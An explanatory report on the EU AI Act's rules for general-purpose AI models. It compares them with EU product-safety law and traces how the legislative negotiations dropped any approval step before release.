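# Why the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models after market placement rather than before

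## What the Act requires of general-purpose models and what placing on the market means

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, binds companies directly in every member state. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI. They ban a few, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for others, such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers general-purpose AI models, which many different products run on. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

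No public authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before a company releases it in the EU, however capable the model is. Some duties begin before release, though. A company must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive) within two weeks if its model passes, or is going to pass, a certain threshold of training computation. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing its model.

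The Act requires a check before sale, the conformity assessment, but the definition in *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, ties it to the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Chapter V contains no equivalent check for general-purpose models. Press reports sometimes overstate what the EU requires. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), for example, described American laboratories as facing two governments that demand review before release, one on each side of the Atlantic.

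### Models, systems and the two tiers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the trained component that does the inferring. Under Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The distinction determines which rules apply because, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

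Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. "Significant generality" is hard to apply to a real model, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with an indicative test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, that amount of computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives transcription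 and weather forecasting as examples of specialised models that don't count as general-purpose even above 10^23 operations. A model below that threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

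The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. Either it has high-impact capabilities, judged using technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines, but a provider may try to rebut this. The count is cumulative. Under the guidelines, it includes the computation a provider uses to generate synthetic training data, even data it later discards, but excludes failed experiments and evaluation runs. Providers may estimate the total to within 30 per cent.

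The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 reform usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed neither threshold. The 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise without amending the Act. The 10^25 figure is in Article 51(2) and remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

France and Germany wanted the higher threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The following spring, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations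 under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The difficulty arises because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, but presumes those capabilities from a fixed number. As training runs grow, the threshold covers models further and further behind the frontier. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure.

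### The duties of providers

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Three articles of the Act set out these duties.

- Article 53 applies to every provider. It must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the authorities; give companies that build on the model the information they need; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and publish a summary of the training content.
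- Article 54 applies to providers established outside the EU, which must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they place the model on the market.
- Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

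Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53, and from the duty to appoint a representative, if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, whose providers must meet the full set of duties even if the model is open-source.

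Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require an outside body to approve the results before release. Providers must be able to show afterwards that they complied. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists three ways to do this: a harmonised standard, a code of practice, or another adequate means that the Commission will assess. Only a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity, and none exists yet for models. According to European Parliament Research, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write one. In practice, providers choose between following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025, and making an individual case to the Commission.

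### Placing on the market

Most of these duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as the first making available, so a provider places a model on the market only once, however many times it is made available afterward.

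Both definitions come from the law on ordinary goods, where supply means shipping a physical product. Recital 97 lists the ways a model can be supplied. One is an application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Others are software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies. The recital also covers providers that do not sell the model itself. As the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, a provider that builds its own model into its own product and markets that product has also placed the model on the market. Without that rule, a company could keep its model out of Chapter V by offering it only inside a chatbot.

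The recital makes an exception for a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use counts as placing on the market, and the Commission interprets it that way in its published answers on the guidelines. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

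A hypothetical Californian company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and opens API access to customers in Lyon in March 2026. It has already notified the Commission, because it knew the model would cross 10^25 operations, and appointed a representative in the Union. The company places the model on the market the day it opens the API to those customers. It needs nobody's consent to do so, but it must have its documentation, copyright policy, risk assessment and security in place. When it adds the same model to a phone app in June, it makes the model available again but does not place it on the market a second time.

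The guidelines set out who counts as the provider in several common supply-chain arrangements. If one firm develops a model for another, the firm that markets it is the provider. If a model is uploaded to a repository, the provider is the uploader, not the host. A model that its developer released only outside the EU counts as placed on the market once someone else builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. The original developer is then the provider, unless it had expressly excluded use in the EU, in which case the firm that built the system is the provider. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. These are the Commission's readings and do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

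### Who supervises

Only the Commission holds these powers over general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council restated this in the recitals of the Omnibus, citing Article 88. National authorities, which supervise most AI systems, can ask the AI Office to obtain information about a model for them.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and handles the daily work of receiving notifications and incident reports, requesting documents and evaluating models. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so a company that reports to the office has legally reported to the Commission. The office is small for its task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published a few days before the office's enforcement powers began, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. In the Omnibus, the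 legislators urged the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent technical experts.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. The panel can send the Commission a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk, and the Commission then decides whether to designate the model.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

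The rules for models took effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to comply with Chapter V for any model they place on the market. For the first year, the Commission could not fine them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

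The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began, and did not change this timetable. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. Where such a system needs a third-party conformity assessment, the Commission now carries it out before the system goes on sale, but the legislators did not add a similar check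 for models.

The only paragraph amended in Chapter V is Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The European Commission's *Article 52* shows no amendment to the consolidated text of that article, which governs notification and designation. Article 93, which empowers the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, also remains in place. The Next Web reported that the power to restrict access to the EU market took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

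## How EU product law controls goods before and after sale

The AI Act borrows several terms from EU law on ordinary goods, including "placing on the market", "conformity assessment", "withdrawal" and "recall". These terms had settled meanings for toys, lifts and boilers long before legislators applied them to software. They are part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety laws.

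The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) contains the template, which consists of definitions, duties for makers and sellers, and checking procedures that legislators can choose from and copy into the law on a particular product. Legislators made a political commitment to follow the decision, but it does not strictly bind them, nor does it bind manufacturers directly. Regulation 765/2008, adopted the same day, covers accreditation (the official vetting of laboratories and certifiers) and the principles of the CE marking. Regulation 2019/1020 gives national authorities their powers over goods on sale. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the official handbook to these rules. It is not binding, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the English chartered accountants' institute,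 describes it as key to interpreting them.

Under what the Blue Guide calls the "Old Approach", European legislators wrote technical detail into the law, product by product. From 1985 they moved to a "New Approach", in which the law sets the safety result that products must achieve and engineers work out the detail in standards. In 2003 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, praised this method for leaving room for innovation and asked to extend it to new areas, which led to the 2008 texts.

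### From safety requirements to the CE marking

Suppose a firm in Brno wants to sell an electric ride-on car for four-year-olds. The 2009 Toy Safety Directive applies until a newer regulation replaces it in August 2030.

The firm starts from the essential requirements, the safety results that a product must achieve. For example, the maker of an electric ride-on toy must limit its top speed to minimise the risk of injury, though the directive gives no figure. Under the 2008 decision, legislators should word such requirements precisely enough to create binding duties and to let someone check a product against them even without a technical standard.

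Harmonised standards supply technical detail that the law leaves out. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. A standard can, for example, set a maximum speed in kilometres per hour and a method for measuring it. A firm can choose another way to meet the law's requirements, but if it follows the standard, the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Member states and the Commission can object to a standard that does not adequately cover those requirements.

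The next step is the conformity assessment. The decision sets out procedures, called modules, that range from the least to the most stringent, and legislators choose among them according to the risk. Toy law has two main routes. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the firm has applied them, it can do the whole assessment itself. It analyses the hazards, tests the car, compiles a technical file and makes sure that the cars leaving the factory match the file. If no suitable standard exists, or the firm has departed from one, the firm must submit a specimen to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The body examines the design and the specimen, then issues or refuses a certificate.

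On both routes, the manufacturer remains responsible for the result. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. That argument is sound about knowledge but does not address incentives, since the firm that knows most about a product's faults may also gain most from overlooking them. Notified bodies partly address this problem for riskier goods. For other goods, the framework relies on later inspection and the manufacturer's liability for damage.

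When the assessment is complete, the firm signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the car, declaring that it complies with all the applicable EU rules and taking full responsibility for that claim. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, although many buyers take it for an official seal of approval. If the firm assessed the car itself, it may not have shown the technical file to anyone outside the company, but it must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. The firm can ship the cars the same afternoon because it does not have to apply to an authority or wait for one to object.

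Other companies in the supply chain have duties too. If the cars came from a factory in Shenzhen, the importer would have to make sure that the manufacturer had carried out the assessment and that the file was available for inspection. A company that sells the cars under its own brand, or alters them in a way that may affect their compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The framework thus includes checks before sale, and a notified body's refusal can stop a product as effectively as an official ban, because the firm cannot lawfully sell it without the certificate. But the maker generally chooses and pays the notified body, which may offer its services throughout the EU. The body decides whether the product meets the requirements and has no general discretion to refuse a conforming product because its benefits seem too small. In 2008, the legislators acknowledged that the existing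 criteria had not ensured a uniformly high standard of work by notified bodies, and they introduced mandatory requirements for any organisation seeking the role.

The assessment covers the product as it is on the day it is placed on the market. This works well for a plastic car but less well for software. According to the law firm Cooley's *The new blue* (2022), the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide suggests that the maker of the final product must foresee the risks of its software at that point, as part of the initial risk assessment. This is easier for a fixed program than for one whose behaviour changes with every update.

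### Market surveillance

After the first sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. Under Regulation 2019/1020, an inspector can demand the technical file, visit the factory unannounced, or buy a car under a false identity and take it apart. If the car fails, the authority can order the firm to correct the fault, stop selling the car, withdraw it from the supply chain, or recall those that families have already bought. The firm has at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, unless the matter is urgent.

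If customs officers suspect that an imported shipment breaks EU product rules, they suspend its release before it reaches the shops and tell the market surveillance authority. The authority then has four working days to ask them to maintain the suspension. If it doesn't, they release the goods, provided the importer has met the other customs conditions, but release does not prove that the goods comply.

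When one member state acts against a dangerous product, the others and the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The 2008 decision added an earlier stage, in which authorities tell interested parties what measures they intend to take and work with the companies concerned. The system's weak point is that authorities have the capacity to inspect only a fraction of the products on sale, so a self-assessed product can stay on sale for years before any official looks at it. The 2008 decision leaves it to member states to give their authorities sufficient powers and resources.

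### Other designs, including waiting periods

The 2008 decision allows legislators to depart from the template if they can justify it. It lists several fields that already have their own comprehensive systems, including medicines, tobacco and cosmetics. Cars also have a separate system. The table compares the framework with four other designs.

| Design | Example | What must happen before sale | Time limit |
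|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Toys | The maker, in some cases with a notified body, shows that the product complies | No waiting period |
| Authorisation | Medicines | A public authority grants permission | 210 days for the European Medicines Agency's opinion, followed by the Commission's decision |
| Type-approval | Cars | A national authority approves the vehicle type | No fixed wait, but sale must await the certificate |
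| Notification with a standstill period | E-cigarettes; cosmetics containing nanomaterials | The company files a notice and waits | Six months |
| Notification without a standstill period | Ordinary cosmetics | The company files a notice | None; sale may follow at once |

Authorisation requires a company to persuade a public body. Under Regulation 726/2004, which governs EU-wide approval of medicines, a company submits its trial data to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The committee has 210 days, or 150 under a fast-track procedure, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions. The medicine stays off the market unless the Commission then approves it.

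Car makers also need an authority's approval, but for each type of vehicle rather than each car. Under Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, technical services carry out the tests, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then certifies that each car matches the approved type. Type approval did not prevent the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which approved diesel cars contained software that cheated in emissions tests. In response, the 2018 regulation strengthened checks on vehicles already on the market and let the Commission fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

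The standstill period lies between these systems and ordinary self-assessment. Under Article 20 of the Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, a company that plans to sell an e-cigarette must notify the authorities of each member state concerned six months in advance. The notice lists ingredients, emissions, toxicological data and nicotine dose, and includes a declaration that the company takes full responsibility for the product's quality and safety. A substantial change to the product requires a new notice. The authorities can use the six months to read the file, ask for missing information and spot a product that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding the limit of 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. The company does not need their approval, so it may start selling after six months if they have not responded.

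EU cosmetics law uses notification both with and without a waiting period. The 2009 Cosmetics Regulation requires companies to enter every product in a central electronic system before placing it on the market. National authorities and poison centres use the information, but the company can start selling as soon as it has filed. For most products containing nanomaterials, whose effects on the body were less certain, Article 16 also requires a separate notice to the Commission six months before the product goes on the market. If the Commission has concerns, it can ask its scientific committee on consumer safety for an opinion, which the committee must deliver within six months of the request. Because the request comes after the notice, the committee's deadline falls after the waiting period ends. The wait therefore gives the Commission time to start an assessment but does not guarantee that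 the assessment will be finished before the product goes on sale.

The size of the danger only partly explains which of these designs applies to a product. A badly guarded lathe can take off a hand, yet its maker can usually assess it alone and sell it the same day, while a face cream with a new nanomaterial has had to wait six months. These differences arose partly because some sectors had their own systems before the common framework existed, and partly because some hazards are more uncertain than others. Engineers understand the hazards of a lathe well, and a standard can describe the guard it needs. EU law already had a precedent for requiring a wait before sale without requiring a permit. The rules for general-purpose AI models require notification but no such wait.

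### High-risk AI systems under Article 43

The Act follows the framework closely for high-risk AI systems. *Article 43* (annotated at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the conformity assessment procedures. Which procedure applies depends on what the system does and what product, if any, it belongs to.

- **Most listed uses:** Annex III of the Act lists sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. Providers of high-risk systems in these fields assess them themselves, without a notified body.
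- **Biometrics:** This group covers remote identification of people, sorting them into categories by bodily features, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. Without them, it must use a notified body.
- **AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices:** The provider follows the procedure in the law on that product and includes the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.
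- **AI in cars, aircraft and machinery:** The sector's own rules govern the check, so AI that performs a safety function in a car goes through type-approval. Machinery joined this group in July 2026.

Developers of software that sorts job applications therefore assess it themselves before it reaches the market, although the Act classes it as high-risk. According to Recital 125, the legislators considered third-party assessment important for complex systems but thought it right to limit its scope "at least in an initial phase", given the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks. A laboratory that can measure the speed of a toy car may not know how to test a recruitment tool for discrimination. This argument rests on what certifiers can do now, so it would weaken as they learned. Article 43(6) accordingly lets the Commission extend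 the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses by delegated act.

If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when the notified-body procedure applies. The same public authority therefore certifies the system before use and supervises it afterward, two jobs that the ordinary framework keeps separate.

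Suppose the Brno toymaker adds a camera and an AI system that stops the motor when a child is about to hit something. The system performs a safety function, and if it counts as high-risk, the firm assesses it together with the toy under the product route. The European Union's Digital Omnibus clarified that an AI safety component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law offers another assessment procedure. However, the same paragraph allows self-assessment based on standards only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the firm has applied them. While those standards have gaps, manufacturers can make little use of self-assessment.

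After an AI system for a listed use such as recruitment has been assessed, the provider completes paperwork similar to that required for toys. The practical guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes three steps between assessment and sale: a written declaration of conformity, which the provider keeps for ten years; the CE marking, in digital form if the system is digital; and, where the Act requires it, registration in an EU database. Registration gives the authorities information about the system but does not start a waiting period. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment, which partly adapts a one-time check to software that changes.

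Notified bodies, which certify products, are still in short supply for AI, and the Omnibus made it easier to recruit them. Those already working under laws such as the ones on toys and medical devices may assess AI in those products if they meet certain criteria, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus also introduced a list of codes for what each body is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A notified body can therefore qualify to assess a product built on a model like GPT, but not to certify the model itself.

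### The Commission's part in assessments before sale

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a more direct role for itself. Its draft of the Omnibus, which the Council of the European Union published, said that the Commission "shall organise and carry out" conformity assessments and tests of certain high-risk systems before they went on the market, though it could delegate the work to notified bodies. If the legislators had accepted this, Commission staff could have tested commercial AI systems and decided whether they met the conditions for sale.

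Under the new Article 75(1e) of the adopted text, the AI Office is responsible for these assessments, but the Commission "shall entrust" them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission therefore now has a formal role in pre-market assessment, but it oversees the notified bodies and does not examine the systems itself. If a notified body does the job inadequately, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

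Under Article 43, a provider that needs a notified body for a biometric system can normally choose any of them. Here the Commission assigns the assessment instead, which should weaken the commercial tie between the certifier and the company it examines. But the AI Office also supervises these systems after release, so if a defect emerges, it may have to investigate a product that passed an assessment for which it was responsible.

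Few systems are likely to go through this procedure. It applies only to high-risk systems that need third-party assessment and that the AI Office supervises. The office mainly supervises systems that a model developer's own group builds on its model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category excludes AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body. The procedure should therefore mainly concern biometric systems from large AI developers and platforms.

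Suppose a developer builds two tools on its own general-purpose model, one that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces and one that ranks job applicants. If the developer has not fully applied the relevant standards, it must ask the Commission to assess the emotion-recognition tool. The developer does its own assessment of the recruitment tool, even though both tools run on the same model and the same office supervises them. Neither tool needs an assessment until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

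## How the rules for general-purpose models came to have no approval step

Product law lets makers sell most goods without a permit, but only after a conformity assessment. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require neither a permit nor a conformity assessment. None of the main drafts between 2021 and 2024 required a provider to get a public body's permission before releasing a model. Negotiators came closest in October 2023, when the Spanish government, then chairing the Council, suggested that outside testers vetted by a public office should examine the most capable models before release. Six weeks later, the text no longer included this proposal.

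### From systems to foundation models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal closely followed product safety law. Most duties fell on the provider of an AI system, much as toy law puts them on the manufacturer, and the strictness of the rules depended on the system's intended purpose. *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Lee and Chaudhry, 2024) describes the proposal as "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI". In a recital, the Commission did ask suppliers of software tools, data and pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used them. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images, and assumed that a firm building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

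A conformity assessment suits that scheme because the assessor knows what the product is for. Someone checking recruitment software can look for the harms such software causes. A model that drafts contracts, writes code and tutors children has no single purpose to check it against. As Lee and Chaudhry point out, its uses span the whole range of risk, so legislators could not put it in one of the Act's existing categories.

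The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and successive presidencies proposed different rules for general-purpose AI. In late 2021 Slovenia added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for an application the Act covered. In 2022 France extended some of the high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that the Czech presidency went further and wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

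Those obligations include a conformity assessment, so on this account the Czech text would have brought general-purpose AI closer to the usual procedure for products than the final Act did. But the rules would have applied to systems and their high-risk uses, and for most such uses the provider does the assessment itself. Kutterer describes the Czech text as extending only certain requirements and identifies two gaps in it. The Council left the details to later Commission rules, which avoided a clash between governments with diverging views, and a provider could escape the obligations by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

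The European Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 added Article 28b on foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covered models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The duties applied regardless of how the model would eventually be used, and Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that a provider had to comply with them before making the model available.

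A provider would have had to check its data sources for bias, reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, meet sustainability standards, and write instructions for companies building on the model. It would also have had to register the model in an EU database before release, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. Kutterer adds that providers would have had to involve independent experts in identifying and reducing foreseeable risks, and document any remaining risks.

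Parliament therefore wanted providers to do a good deal before release, some of it with outside experts, but still left them to decide whether their models complied. The experts would have helped with testing without certifying the result, and providers would have informed the authorities about a model by registering it, without needing their approval.

### The proposal for vetted testers

By autumn 2023 the Act was in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text. On 17 October Spain, which held the Council presidency, sent the other governments a note to prepare for the trilogue a week later. An annex to the note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described possible compromises on foundation models but did not include draft legal text.

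The presidency suggested basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. Before releasing or retraining a very capable model, the provider would have to submit it to regular red-teaming (adversarial testing). Testers from outside the company would do this, and the new AI Office would vet them, keep a register of them and receive the results. The provider would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks. After release, the Office would organise regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers.

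The outside testing would also have covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. The presidency suggested a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, with both figures still open to negotiation.

This was external vetting before release, but not an approval procedure. The note set no pass mark and no deadline for the Office to respond, and it did not require the provider to wait for a reply. The Office could take corrective action after investigating an alert, including suspending the model "as a last resort". As with notified bodies, a public authority would have decided who was qualified to do the testing, but the testers could only report what they found and could not refuse a certificate.

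Elsewhere in the same note, the presidency proposed an approval step for companies that wanted to test a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment or credit software, in real conditions before putting it on the market. The Council's earlier text had let such a trial go ahead if the national market surveillance authority did not object within 30 days. The presidency now wanted the authority to approve the trial, with silence for 45 days counting as approval. The negotiators therefore knew how to write an approval step with a deadline, but they did not suggest one for releasing the most capable models.

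Industry objected even to the testing. The German developer Aleph Alpha and the European AI Forum, a network of AI associations, responded on 24 October, the day of the trilogue, in a statement available from the French association Hub France IA (2024). They complained that the role of the vetted testers was "not sufficiently clear" and that the new requirements would raise costs and delay companies' entry to the market. In a paper circulated the same month, Google (2023) opposed tiers altogether. It argued that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk, and that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only when someone deploys it in a high-risk use.

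### What became of the testers in November

Kohn and van Neerven report that, at the trilogue of 24 October, agreement on a tiered approach appeared likely and Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft under which providers of the most powerful models would register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

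Two days later it added a plan for supervision. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), "high-impact" models would face adversarial evaluation by internal or qualified external red teams. The October note had made outside testers compulsory. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* reports that under the plan the Commission could also delegate its own audits of models to vetted red-teamers.

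The talks broke down on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Several governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The main opponents, Italy, France and Germany, set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

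The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits, with details such as the number of parameters, the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security. A governance body could check that developers did this, but with no sanctions at first. The EU could add sanctions later, but only after an impact assessment and only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem. The governments also rejected separate tiers for models.

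They drew on the logic of product law, which regulates products by purpose, to argue for keeping models almost entirely out of binding regulation. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. They suggested European standards under the New Legislative Framework for general-purpose systems and opposed "un-tested norms" for models.

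The joint paper did not immediately speed up the negotiations, although Reuters had expected it to, in a report published by Euronews as *EU AI Act* (2023). The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened the duties, and another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

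The next day the presidency sent governments a full legal text in a second note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the October one. In its covering pages, the presidency described the provisions on models as containing "only very limited obligations". The text dropped the vetted testers, who would have had a routine role before a model's release, and their register. It instead gave the Commission a "power to conduct ex-post evaluations", under which it could demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission could use this power if the provider's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks.

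That text kept external red-teaming only as a documentation requirement. Providers had to describe any internal or external adversarial testing "where applicable". The final Act is stricter, since Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to carry out adversarial testing, but Recital 114 lets them use internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. This is close to the option in the plan of 7 November. The final Act also drops "ex-post" from the title of the evaluation power, now in Article 92.

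### The December deal and the final text

Negotiators reached a political agreement in talks that ended on 9 December 2023, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The deal kept the two tiers and made the duties on models binding, although the three governments had wanted self-regulation. But it left much of the detail to codes of practice, which suited the governments' wish for rules that could develop with experience.

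The deal also lowered the amount of training computation above which a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities and fall into the upper tier. The threshold fell from 10^26 operations in the text of 28 November to 10^25. Kutterer reports that figures from 10^21 to 10^26 had been under discussion.

Lawyers and officials turned the agreement into a finished law over the following months. The final Act differs from the November text in two ways that relate to control before release. The November text required a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model met the criteria. The final Article 52 also counts the two weeks from when it becomes known that the criteria "will be met", so the Commission may hear of a model while the provider is still training it. The November text would also have given a presumption of conformity to a provider that followed an approved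 code of practice. The final Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, as product law does.

The rules that remained were largely duties to keep and share information. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) classified every requirement in the final text and found that most require disclosure to public authorities or to companies building on a model. Only one, the summary of training data, requires disclosure to the public.

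### What the final chapter takes from product law

The table sets the main features of the New Legislative Framework against the final rules for general-purpose models.

| Feature of product law | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Duties tied to placing on the market | Yes, with the definition adapted to software |
| One company responsible for the product | Yes, the provider |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
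| Representative in the EU | Yes, for providers outside the EU, with an open-source exception |
| Presumption of conformity for following harmonised standards | Yes, although no such standard exists yet |
| Restriction, withdrawal and recall | Yes, at the Commission's request |
| Conformity assessment | No |
| Notified bodies | No |
| Declaration of conformity | No |
| CE marking | No |
| Supervision by national authorities | No, the Commission supervises |

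The rules for general-purpose models include no conformity assessment, so they also lack the notified bodies, declaration and marking that depend on it. A model provider still evaluates its model, but the Act prescribes no procedure that ends in a finding that the model complies.

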